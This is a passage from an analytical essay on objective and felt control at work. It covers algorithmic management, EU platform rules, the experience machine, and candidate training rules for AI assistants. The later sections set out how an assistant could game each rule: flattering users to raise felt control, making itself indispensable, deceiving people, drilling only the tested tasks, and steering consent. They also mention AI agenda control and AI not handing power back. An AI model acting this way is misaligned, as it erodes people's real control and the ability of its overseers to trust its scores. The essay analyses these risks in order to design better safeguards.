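Defenders of the demand-control model can question how the Danish study measured control. It gave workers scores according to their occupation, age and sex, and among people with the same score, the better educated probably have more real control. Adjusting for education may therefore also have adjusted for control that the scores missed, though the data cannot show whether it did. It is not enough to reply that education raises people's control, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect. If control protected people, those with more of it should still be healthier than others with the same education.

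Reverse causation, in which early illness changes the job or the worker's view of it, is the easiest objection to test. Kivimäki and colleagues left out cases from the first three years, when undiagnosed disease was most likely to have affected people's answers. The estimate rose to 1.31, and it was 1.30 when they left out the first five years, so early disease does not seem to explain the association.

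### Depression

Evidence on depression is somewhat stronger. Salonen, Falkstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a European job exposure matrix (EuroJEM) for psychosocial exposures*, followed nearly six million workers in Finland, Norway and Sweden. They took workers' control from a job-exposure matrix and diagnoses from specialist care, so a worker's mood could not affect both measures. Men in occupations where at least half of workers had low decision authority were diagnosed with depression at 1.50 times the rate of men in occupations where fewer than a quarter did. For men in occupations between these two groups, the ratio was 1.23, so men's risk rose in steps as authority fell. For women, the ratio between the highest and lowest groups was 1.28.

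The figures for the four types of job, again for men, compare each type with low-strain jobs:

| | Low demands | High demands |
|---|---|---|
| **High authority** | 1 | 0.79 |
| **Low authority** | 1.18 | 1.19 |

Authority made more difference to the risk of depression in demanding jobs, as Karasek's model implies. But demands did not increase the risk even when authority was low, and they were associated with less depression when it was high. This may be because demanding jobs with high authority are often well-paid professional ones. Salonen and colleagues also think their matrix may measure demands poorly.

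The estimates adjust for age and education but not for income or earlier depression. A man who has been depressed since his twenties may have ended up in a job with little authority because of it, and leaving out the first few years of follow-up would not correct for that.

### Whose assessment predicts health?

Workers' own reports of their control at work generally predict heart disease more strongly than outside assessments do, but this is weak support for the view that believing one has control is what matters. Reporting bias could inflate the link for workers' reports, and misclassification could weaken it for outside assessments. Workers also know details of their jobs that a job-exposure matrix leaves out. Their answers mix objective control with their opinion of it, and the studies cannot separate the two.

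The outside assessments are better evidence about objective control. Low control as judged by managers predicted heart disease in Whitehall II, and low authority as judged from occupations predicted depression in the Nordic countries. Unless social class explains both results, actual working conditions affect health, regardless of what workers report on a questionnaire. These conditions may still do harm through workers' beliefs, since people in jobs with little authority usually know they have little.

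A large employer could run an experiment to separate the effects of class and control on health, by giving randomly chosen teams authority over their pace and breaks and seeing whether they stayed healthier. Bonde and colleagues report that no large workplace trial has been completed. Heart disease takes years to develop, so a trial would need either a great many workers or an earlier outcome, such as blood pressure or depression.

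### What software takes over from managers

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues introduced the term *algorithmic management* in 2015 in a study of drivers for Uber and Lyft. It means using software to do what a human manager would otherwise do. Its main functions affect decision latitude differently:

| Function | Example | Part of decision latitude it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating | An app offers a courier one delivery at a time and sets the route | Decision authority over which task to do and when; skill discretion, if planning routes was part of the job |
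| Monitoring | A scanner records the seconds between a warehouse worker's picks | Decision authority over pace and breaks |
| Rating | Software ranks call-centre staff by how quickly they finish calls | Skill discretion, because handling a difficult call well no longer pays |
| Dismissing | A platform closes a driver's account when his rating falls too low | All of it, since he loses the job; the threat also makes the other functions harder to ignore |

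Formal measures of control can miss the effect of monitoring. The warehouse worker can still stop for ten minutes, so a simple count of her possible actions does not fall. But she can no longer rest that long without losing her job. A score based on the goals she could reach would fall, provided that it included that goal.

Many firms now use such software. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. About 90% of the American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two thirds had at least one concern, such as unclear responsibility for mistakes, software whose reasoning they could not follow, or harm to workers' health. The survey also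 counted software that only partly automates a manager's task, so the figures do not show how many workers take orders from a program.

The European Commission's research centre surveyed workers instead, and published more than 70,000 responses the same year. More than a third of the workers said that digital tools recorded their working hours, and about a quarter said that software allocated their working time.

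There is less evidence on how management by algorithm affects workers. Daniel Ravid and colleagues pooled 94 samples in 2022 and found that electronic monitoring did not improve performance on average, and that monitored workers reported slightly more stress. The correlation was about 0.11, so monitoring accounts for around 1% of the differences in stress between workers. For a 2025 report, Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 people who worked for American platforms, mostly in Texas. Nearly a third had lost access to an account at some point, and almost half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The sample isn't representative, but it shows that workers can lose their jobs because of a mistake.

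Drivers don't necessarily feel controlled, however. Lindsey Cameron spent seven years studying ride-hailing and concluded in 2024 that the apps keep drivers willing by offering them constant but narrow choices. Drivers can accept or decline each trip, follow a suggestion to move to a busier area or try to outwit the app, and any of these can make them feel skilful and in charge. But the company sets the fare, the options and the penalties. As the 24-card experiment suggested, a few real choices may be enough to make someone feel in control. Drivers surveyed about whether they decide for themselves could therefore report high decision authority in a job that gives them little.

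Algorithmic management also makes job-exposure matrices less accurate. If one warehouse times its pickers to the second and another lets them plan their own rounds, a matrix gives both groups the same score. Researchers would need to know which software each employer uses and what it decides.

### The EU's rules for platforms

The European Union's Platform Work Directive came into force in December 2024, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers *digital labour platforms*, companies that organise work such as food delivery and ride-hailing through an app or website. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

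Its other rules address the functions of algorithmic management:

- **Allocating and rating.** Platforms must tell workers which automated systems they use and what mainly determines the decisions. Workers can ask a human to explain and review a decision that significantly affects them.
- **Monitoring.** Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state or on their private conversations, or collect data while they are not working.
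- **Dismissing.** Only a human being may decide to suspend or close an account.

Platforms must also assess the effects of their automated systems at least every two years and may not use them in ways that put undue pressure on employees or endanger their health.

These rules mostly give workers information and a way to appeal. A courier who learns why the app sent her a bad job can better predict the results of her actions, which can increase her objective control. But she still has no say over her route or pace, and a platform can comply fully while giving workers very little decision authority. The rule against undue pressure could change that, depending on how strictly national authorities and courts interpret it.

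The directive also does not cover most of the firms in the OECD's survey, because warehouses and call centres are not normally platforms. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workers in general.

### When the AI speaks first

An assistant can reduce someone's sense of control at work without managing them. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 people four videos of a team meeting in which an AI system called TAI sat on the table in front of the team's leader. TAI was actually a speaker in a decorated pot that played recorded lines. In some videos it gave precise, useful suggestions, and in others vague or partly wrong ones. It either spoke only when someone addressed it or joined in repeatedly without being asked. When the team discussed holidays, for example, the capable and proactive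 version suggested that everyone mark their dates on a shared calendar.

Half the participants were supervisors in real life and answered as if they were the leader. The rest reported to a supervisor, and answered as members of the team judging the leader. The table gives average ratings of the leader's autonomy, from 1 to 5, on a questionnaire about freedom to make decisions and act on them:

| | Less capable AI, spoke when asked | Less capable AI, joined in unasked | Capable AI, spoke when asked | Capable AI, joined in unasked |
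|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering as the leader | 3.76 | 3.73 | 3.71 | 2.44 |
| Answering as the team | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.59 | 2.40 |

For people answering as the leader, neither the AI's competence nor its proactivity reduced autonomy by itself, but together they reduced it by about 1.3 points. Research on Karasek's model has struggled to find this kind of clear interaction. People could dismiss an AI that interrupted with poor ideas, and could use a capable one that waited. One participant wrote of the capable, proactive version that "it was almost like there was no way I could say anything different".

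Belief in one's own ability followed a different pattern. On a scale from 1 to 7, people answering as the leader rated theirs at 5.79 with the capable AI that waited to be asked, 4.55 with the less capable one that waited, and 4.21 with the capable one that joined in unasked. So good help raised their confidence as long as they decided when to have it. Overall, people rated the job as most meaningful when the AI was less capable, but it would be odd for a firm to buy a worse assistant for that reason when a capable one that waits leaves its user's autonomy almost unchanged.

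Fifty people imagined themselves in a short video, which is limited evidence about work. The videos may also have differed in ways other than the AI. Participants noticed that the leader often corrected the poor suggestions, so he may have seemed more in charge because he did more. The proactive AI interrupted as well as taking the initiative, and people might resent interruptions from a colleague too.

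The leader had the same authority in principle in all four meetings, since TAI could only make suggestions. On the options view, he had the most control when TAI was capable, whether or not it waited, because he could take or ignore its ideas. But if he came to feel that he could not say anything different and stopped trying, TAI would in practice be making the team's decisions.

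## Whether felt control matters apart from its effects

As in the team leader's case, most reasons for caring about felt control concern its effects, such as whether people keep trying. Philosophers also ask whether feeling in control is good for a person in itself or only because of its effects. Experiments on effort or health can't answer this, because they measure only those effects.

### Nozick's experience machine

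The best-known argument about the value of feelings comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can give people any experience they like. A client floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and thinks she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose her next experiences from a large library. Inside the tank, she doesn't know that she is there. Nozick thought that we would refuse to plug in for life, and gave three reasons:

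1. We want actually to do things, and the experience of doing them is not enough.
2. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind.
3. We want to be open to a reality deeper than anything people can build.

If any of Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine is sound, something besides experience matters. Experience may still matter too, and Nozick later wrote that happiness can be precious. Applied to control, the argument would show that feeling in control can't fully replace having control, though the feeling might still be worth something.

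Nozick even suggests that we want some experiences of doing things only because we first want to do those things. If feeling in control is one of these experiences, it has no value of its own.

Nozick also imagined a *result machine*, which would bring about any result that its user would have produced. Its user would make a real difference, unlike the person in the tank, but Nozick still found the machine disturbing because it would live people's lives for them. The bookkeeper's assistant is a modest version of this machine. If Nozick is right, the options view is also incomplete, because having the results is not enough.

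### Fear, habit and risk

Nozick's main target was hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. Hedonists reply that people refuse the experience machine for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. They may be afraid of the tank, expect the machine to break down, worry about their families or prefer the life they are used to.

In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the last of these explanations by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a program, and that they could now unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results:

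| What students learned about their real life | Chose to return to it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared about reality as much as Nozick supposed, most of those offered Monaco should have taken it. De Brigard concluded that people favour the life they already have, whether or not it is real, which psychologists call *status quo bias*. But the result is also a problem for hedonists, because half the students turned down a millionaire's life that would presumably be more pleasant. Each group had only about 24 students, so the true figure for Monaco could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, also points out that reversing the choice doesn't remove status quo bias, because the bias now favours the machine.

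In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2013) tried to design a neutral choice between the machine and reality. He first gave Nozick's original case to 79 students, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused the machine had ignored the rules of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would fail. Weijers then asked other students to advise a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best times in the machine. This time 54.5% recommended the machine, and Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

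Fear and habit therefore seem to explain much of the refusal that Nozick relied on. But they don't explain all of it, because about 45% of the students still recommended reality for Boris, even though the machine offered him a far more enjoyable life. Hedonists would have to say that all of these students were mistaken. Some may have been, since the new scenario may have its own biases.

Rowland thought that many of those who recommended the machine might value reality but value pleasure more. To test this, he made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people recommended the real one. He did not let them answer that the lives were equally good, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a serious mistake. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said, when explaining their choice, that it made no difference.

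*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) raises a stronger objection to comparisons between two lives that feel exactly the same. When choosing reality means giving up nothing, anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that it matters should choose it. Rowland's result therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much. The recommendations of the students who chose reality for Boris are better evidence of how much, because they were choosing less pleasure for him.

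De Brigard (2025) maintains his view in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adding risk aversion to the explanations and pointing to people who find meaning in Second Life, an online virtual world. But people in Second Life meet other real people, who respond to what they do. They have real control over a virtual place, unlike the person in the tank.

### Real decisions and the feeling of deciding

Weijers's surveys also happen to test whether people care that control is real. In the 2011 version of the Boris scenario, students read that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 (60%) recommended it. In the 2012 version, students read that it only *felt* as if people made decisions there, and 54.5% recommended it. The 6-point drop could easily be chance in samples of this size. The students may not have cared whether the decisions were real, or the change may have been too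 small to notice in a long story.

Other features of the machine matter more to people. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) asked 140 Americans about a machine that each person uses alone, and 42% said it would be best for them to accept a permanent place. In a second version, all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own, and 68% of 101 people accepted. Much of the attraction of reality therefore seems to be the people in it. Because the machine takes away control, company and surroundings together, people's refusal to enter it doesn't show how much they value control.

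### Two architects

Two new cases, adapted from Nozick's argument, change only control. Nobody has surveyed people about them.

Victor is an architect who feels in control of his career. He doesn't know that a rich aunt pays firms to hire him and has a team replace his drawings with better ones, which he takes for his own. His career would have gone just as well if he had been careless, so the contingency between his efforts and his success is zero. His friends and his city are real, and he never finds out about the arrangement.

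Nora is an architect who really does direct her career. She chooses her projects and persuades her clients, and the buildings go up as she drew them. If asked, she agrees that she brought all this about, but she feels as though her life were happening by itself while she watched. Suppose that this feeling never makes her try less, and that she has enough other pleasures to be as happy as Victor overall.

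Nozick's first reason applies to Victor, because he doesn't do what he thinks he does. He may still be kind and hardworking, but he isn't the successful architect he believes he is. Nora lacks only the experience of being in control. None of Nozick's three reasons explains what is wrong with her life, because she acts, has a definite character and lives in the real world. If her life is still worse than that of a colleague who directs her own career and feels that she does, then felt control matters apart from its effects.

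How much Victor has lost depends on how the aunt ensures that he succeeds. Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes *guidance control*, which a person has when he guides his own behaviour as free agents do, from *regulative control*, which also requires that he could have done otherwise. Suppose the aunt only watches, ready to replace any bad drawing, and Victor never makes one. He could not have failed, so the contingency is still zero. But he drew the buildings himself, and he is right to feel that he did. He seems to have lost much less than the Victor whose drawings the team replaced, although a measure based only on the link between effort and success would give both men the same score.

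Our verdicts on Victor and Nora are probably not symmetrical. If Victor learned the truth, he would want the control he thought he had, and having enjoyed the feeling would be little comfort. Nora already knows what she has and what she lacks, so she has nothing to discover. She is also much harder to imagine as the story requires, because readers are likely to picture someone depressed who will sooner or later give up, and to judge that person instead.

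The freebie problem also affects both cases. Anyone who gives control or the feeling of control any weight will judge an architect who has both to be better off than the person in either case. To find out how much the feeling is worth in itself, we would have to ask how much other enjoyment Nora should give up to have it.

### Three answers

Felt control could be valuable only for its effects, valuable in itself when it is accurate, or valuable in itself even when it is false. Two comparisons distinguish these positions. The first compares Nora with the colleague who feels in control. The second compares Victor with a man who has the same arranged career but correctly feels that he isn't in control of it. The two people in each comparison are equally happy.

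| Felt control is valuable | Is Nora worse off than her colleague? | Does Victor's feeling make him better off than the other man? |
|---|---|---|
| Only through its effects | No | No |
| In itself, when accurate | Yes | No |
| In itself, even when false | Yes | Yes |

The best argument for the view that only effects count is that felt control works like an instrument. A pilot wants the altimeter to show a safe height because she wants to be at a safe height, and an altimeter stuck at a reassuring number is useless to her. Felt control is likewise a guide to whether acting is worthwhile. The view also fits the theory that a person's life goes well when her desires are fulfilled. As *The Elements of Well-Being* explains, that theory counts a fulfilled desire whether or not the person knows about it, so if Nora wanted to direct her career, she has what she wanted.

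But a feeling can be a signal and still matter in itself. Pain warns people of injury, but a pain that warned of nothing would still be bad for the person who had it. Nora may want to feel in control as well as to be in control. Seven experiments by Bucknoff, in *Motivator and moralizer*, suggest that people seek out experiences that give them a strong sense of agency. If Nora wants such experiences for their own sake, the desire theory implies that she lacks something after all. A defender can answer that people seek these experiences because they are pleasant, and that Nora has other pleasures.

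The view that accurate feelings are valuable in themselves draws on Nozick's later book *The Examined Life* (1989). He describes a man who is proud of his art while the critics who praise it snicker behind his back. The man wants them to admire his work, not merely to enjoy believing that they do. Nozick concludes that we want our important emotions to fit the facts. On this view, feeling in control is good when it is a response to real control, as pride is good when it is a response to real achievement. This accounts for both cases, since Victor lacks control and Nora has it but doesn't feel it.

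Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because the man who rightly feels like a passenger is accurate too, and that alone gives him little reason to be glad. A worse problem is that felt control is usually only partly accurate. The shopkeeper, for example, feels fully in control but succeeds half the time. If only exact feelings have value, hardly anyone's sense of control has any, because people in experiments judge their control only roughly. If rough accuracy is enough, we still have to decide how rough it can be, and the comparison with pride doesn't settle that.

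The view that even a false feeling of control is valuable in itself rests on the idea that something can be good for a person only if it affects her experience. According to Theunissen, the philosopher Richard Kraut holds that all the components of well-being are experiences, and that an experience doesn't become less valuable for us just because it is an illusion. *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being* similarly concludes that only *feeling* secure contributes directly to well-being. Someone could likewise argue that objective control matters for what it brings, while felt control is part of the experience of living a good life.

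Theunissen objects that, if Kraut were right, it would make no difference to the quality of our lives whether our friends really cared about us. Nozick makes a similar point that few of us would want children to have a happy life that depended on deceptions they never detected. General principles seem to mislead people here. Weijers reports that when he asks non-philosophers whether an event can make their lives worse if they never feel its effects, their answers often contradict what they say about being insulted behind their backs.

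On a milder version of the view, real control is valuable in itself and so is the feeling of control, even when it is false. Victor then has one of the two goods, and the view can still accept that he has lost something. People may also find small doses of false feeling acceptable. Nozick did not object to using the experience machine for a while. In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, support rose from 29% for an experience machine to 53% for a pill that gives pleasure without cutting people off from the world.

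But if a false feeling of control has value of its own, more of it might make up for less real control. Suppose the shopkeeper's assistant made his plans a little worse each year and praised them a little more. Unless real control always counts for more, enough praise would leave him no worse off, and telling him the truth would take away something good as well as upset him.

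## Ways to weigh objective and felt control

Before training an assistant, a developer has to decide whether praise can make up for lost control, because training requires a rule for what counts as helping. Six possible rules lead to different conclusions about the bookkeeper and the shopkeeper, and an assistant could game each one differently.

### The two cases in bits

With an exponent of 2 and no discount for delay, goal-attainment power gives these scores, shown beside channel capacity:

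| | Calculation | Goal-attainment power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper at the start, working alone | log₂ (4 × 1²) | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| With the assistant, pursuing everything | log₂ (16 × 1²) | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| With the assistant, giving up half the time | log₂ (16 × 0.5²) | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| If she lost the assistant after a year | log₂ (2 × 1²) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Shopkeeper at the start | log₂ (4 × 1²) | 2 bits | 2 bits |
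| After a year of praise | log₂ (4 × 0.5²) | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The shopkeeper's channel capacity stays at 2 bits because he could still plan carefully. The bookkeeper has 1 bit without the assistant if she would pursue both results she can still manage. If she gave up on half of those attempts as well, she would have log₂ (2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit.

When someone stops believing she has control, a score based on actual behaviour falls only if the loss of belief changes what she does. The bookkeeper has stopped feeling that the work is hers and has also started giving up, but only the giving up lowers her score. If she felt the same way but finished everything, she would still have 4 bits. The shopkeeper's mistaken belief doesn't lower his score either. If his assistant praised every plan but secretly corrected it before he acted, he would have 2 bits again, even though he would be just as mistaken.

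The bookkeeper's return to exactly 2 bits also depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 1 instead of 2, she would have log₂ (16 × 0.5) = 3 bits, so the assistant would have left her better off even though she gives up half the time.

### Six rules

Three of the rules have been defended in published proposals: objective control alone, objective control under actual behaviour, and letting the person decide what to hand over. The other three were written for this comparison, although parts of the rule with floors appear in published work.

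| Rule | Bookkeeper | Shopkeeper | What a developer must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective control alone (channel capacity) | Better off | No change | What each possible action would bring about |
| Felt control alone | Worse off | Better off | People's reports of how much control they have |
| Objective control under actual behaviour (goal-attainment power) | No change | Worse off | How often people would reach each goal they pursued |
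| Weighted sum of goal-attainment power and felt control | Worse off | Depends on the weight | Both, and how much of one is worth how much of the other |
| Objective control with floors on accurate beliefs, retained skill and endorsement | Not acceptable, because she has lost skill | Not acceptable, because his beliefs are false | Options, predictions compared with results, unaided work, and whether people endorse the arrangement |
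| Letting the person decide what to hand over | Acceptable if she chose it knowingly and can reverse it | Not acceptable, because he doesn't know what the praise costs him | What people knew when they chose, and whether they can change their minds |

### Counting only options or only feelings

Salge and Polani, Du and colleagues, and Ellis and colleagues all use versions of objective control alone. Besides their study with 18 programmers, Ellis and colleagues tested their coding assistant with a language model that stood in for the programmer. The simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems was on average 192% higher with their assistant than with one trained in a more ordinary way. This is evidence that this kind of help can let someone achieve more. But a simulated programmer doesn't lose heart or get out of practice, so this test can't show whether a person would end up like the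 bookkeeper.

An assistant could game this rule by adding options that nobody wants, like the board of switches. It could also make itself indispensable, because the rule doesn't account for what the bookkeeper could do alone.

Felt control alone is easier to game. *The Illusion of Control* (2018) reports two studies of settings that were supposed to adjust what appeared in people's social media feeds. It found that people were more satisfied when the settings were present, whether or not they worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, people often blamed themselves, even if the settings worked at random. Satisfaction is not the same as felt control, but *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) cites earlier research in which sham buttons for a feed raised people's feelings of control and trust.

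In Klusowski and colleagues' lottery experiments, by contrast, choosing a number rarely made people feel more likely to win. The results may differ because the players knew the odds, whereas a user can hardly tell what a feed would have contained without the setting. Much of an assistant's work is equally hard to check, so a sham control could work well there.

People might also lose real control without noticing. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the research organisation RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux says that handing decisions to AI could feel like a convenience or even a relief. An assistant that aimed only to make people feel in control would have no reason to tell them what they were losing.

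### Scoring what people actually do

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed an early version of the rule based on actual behaviour. The score comes from the assistant's model of how people behave, which may be wrong. In the 2026 version, they warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour. If the assistant's model of the bookkeeper did not account for her giving up, the assistant would credit her with 4 bits and find nothing to fix. The satisfaction floor would provide an outside check, because an analyst estimates it from records of what people wanted and got.

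An assistant could also raise the score by deceiving people in ways that made them more effective. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about one another's behaviour and what the assistant's own model predicts. This would discourage lies about colleagues or customers, but it wouldn't help the shopkeeper, because he is mistaken about his own plans. To cover his case, a developer would have to add a second penalty for the gap between how often people expect to succeed and how often they do.

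### Adding the two together

Someone who thinks that felt control has value of its own might simply add it to objective control. Suppose each person rates their control from 0 to 10, and that both start at 6. The bookkeeper's rating falls to 3 and the shopkeeper's rises to 10. Their scores are then

goal-attainment power + weight × rating.

| Weight for each point of the rating | Either person at the start | Bookkeeper now | Shopkeeper now |
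|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 6 |

At any weight above 0.5, the shopkeeper counts as better off, although his plans fail half the time.

A lower weight doesn't solve the problem, because it only changes how many rating points offset a given loss of objective control. At a weight of 0.25, four extra points on the rating count as much as 1 bit. The assistant could therefore halve the number of results he can reliably bring about, from 4 to 2, and exactly offset the loss by flattering him enough to raise his rating four points.

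If felt control has any weight above zero, some flattery raises the score. When the assistant praises an order the shopkeeper has already sent, the praise can't make the order worse, but it still raises his rating. A compliment also takes only one sentence, whereas teaching him to plan better might take months and would at first make him feel less competent. An assistant that learned from such a score would probably learn to compliment him before it learned to teach him.

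### Floors that gains cannot buy off

Instead of trading one kind of control for another, a developer could maximise objective control but forbid the assistant to let certain things fall too low. Three floors would cover the losses in the two cases:

- **Accurate beliefs.** People's predictions of their own success must roughly match their results. The shopkeeper expects every plan to work and half of them do, so he is 50 percentage points out.
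- **Retained skill.** People must still be able to do without the assistant what they could do before they had it. The bookkeeper has gone from 4 results to 2.
- **Endorsement.** People must agree with how they and the assistant divide the work once they know its effects.

The floors on beliefs and endorsement draw on Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment, which includes false beliefs and actions that don't fit a person's values. The structure resembles a variant that Heitzig and Potham describe, in which an assistant helps whoever it is working for but may take an action only if people's combined long-term power isn't expected to fall below its present level. Their constraint is meant for groups of people and doesn't refer to beliefs or endorsement.

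The skill floor need not reduce the bookkeeper's options. Of her 16 results, the assistant could handle the 12 she never produced alone and leave her the original four. She would have 4 bits with the assistant and 2 without it. The drawback is the time she would spend on payroll and tax returns, which may matter a good deal to her or her firm.

The floors must refer to what people could do at the start. Suppose that the firm compares each month with the one before and overlooks a 5% drop as too small to measure reliably. After a year the bookkeeper could have

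4 × 0.95¹² ≈ 2.2

results left without ever failing a check.

An assistant could game the floors too. It could drill her on the few tasks that the firm tests, or make her predictions accurate by persuading her that she will fail, so that she does. It could also win her endorsement through persuasion. Testing her on randomly chosen tasks would help with the drilling, but the other two tricks are harder to detect.

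### Taking the assistant away

*Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) warns that large learning systems can look successful on measures such as engagement while narrowing what learners can do once support is reduced. Testing the assistant alone doesn't reveal this. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), for example, usefully checks whether assistants guide simulated students without stating the answer, but it doesn't measure what real students would retain. Researchers can test this directly by removing the assistant and seeing what people can do without it.

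Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, did this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. People worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some of them with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so they treated skipping a problem as giving up.

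| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the practice problems, but AI users could pass that check with the AI's answers, so their group kept more of the weak students. The second experiment gave an unaided test beforehand, and the gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, although it was in the reading experiment.

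In the second experiment, 61% of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. This group later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done similarly well beforehand, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may already have been more patient.

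A session of about 15 minutes can't have weakened anyone's arithmetic skills. The other group had had more practice, and people who have just lost a tool may be annoyed or find unaided work slow by comparison. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts. A firm testing the bookkeeper should therefore have her work without the assistant for several days, perhaps on copies of last year's accounts so that mistakes do no damage.

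The firm should also record which tasks she attempts, as well as which she completes. If she attempts all four of her old tasks and completes two, she has lost skill. If she attempts only two and completes both, she may have lost only the belief that she can do the others, and successful practice might restore that belief. Regular tests would provide some of that practice.

### Whether people could take the task back

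Someone may keep her skills and still be unable to take a task back. In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Restoring it requires keeping the necessary expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and ways for people to deliberate together.

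Their model of collective decisions uses *decisive coalitions*, groups whose members can settle a matter by agreeing, and tracks how many people and AI systems the smallest such groups contain. For example, if any two members of a three-person committee can approve a payment, there are three smallest coalitions, all human. If an AI system replaces one person, two of the three coalitions include it. If a second AI system replaces another person, the two systems can approve payments without the remaining person. The smallest coalitions still have two members each, so the change shows up only in their composition.

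AI can also reduce people's influence without having a vote, by deciding which options reach the people who choose. Moon and Boudreaux call this *agenda control*. The bookkeeper's assistant does this on a small scale when it leaves a supplier off the list.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why the loss could become permanent: AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI from many decisions at once might cost too much. The bookkeeper's firm can still switch her assistant off, so only the last two apply to her. To test them, the firm would need to check her skill and whether she could read the assistant's records, get into the accounts herself and finish the payroll on time.

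Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret on its own because it falls both when the assistant improves and when people stop checking. A firm could tell its staff that it will occasionally plant errors in the assistant's work, then count how many the staff catch.

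RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. Such an audit could show that a committee had lost control while each of its members still felt in charge, but it would provide little evidence of whether the bookkeeper feels her work is her own.

### Letting the person decide

Floors can take control away from the people they protect. *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026) studied AI meant to support learners' reflection and found that the system could limit learners by determining when and how they should reflect. The paper argues that the main question is who has the authority to decide how much help an AI gives, and that learners should keep that authority.

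Ethical guidelines have for years defended people's power to choose which decisions to delegate. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) set out five principles for AI in *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, and the 2019 edition describes one of them, autonomy, as "the power to decide (whether to decide)". The Future of Life Institute's *Human Control Principle* gives the example of a walking robot whose operator has agreed to let it choose where each foot lands. Khoo, Ryan and colleagues point out in *Balance Human Agency & AI Assistance* that widely accepted AI principles are mostly too general to apply, and they turn some of the risks into research questions about how people choose, own, learn and work.

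People seem to want different arrangements for different tasks. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) asked 21 people about household robots and found that they cared more about keeping their sense of agency when a task seemed riskier. Their sense of agency fell more when a third party programmed or operated the robot than when the robot acted by itself. Companies usually program AI assistants, so choosing which tasks to hand over may not be enough for people who also care who sets the assistant's behaviour. The sample was small, and 18 of the 21 were women, all of them under 35.

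The bookkeeper might reasonably decide to give up tax returns for good. But if nobody told her that she would lose the skill, she agreed only to the convenience. If she wants the work back after a year, she may find that she can't do it any more, and handing it over again will look like her free choice. *When History Overrides Intent* treats the ability to revise an earlier instruction as part of keeping authority over an assistant. For the bookkeeper, that would mean being able to reverse the handover, which takes skill as well as permission.

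An assistant could get around this rule through the way it asks. It could offer to take over "all routine accounts" at once, make handing over the default, or ask late on a Friday. The shopkeeper would happily agree to keep receiving praise, but his agreement would mean more if he had first seen how many of his plans failed with and without it.

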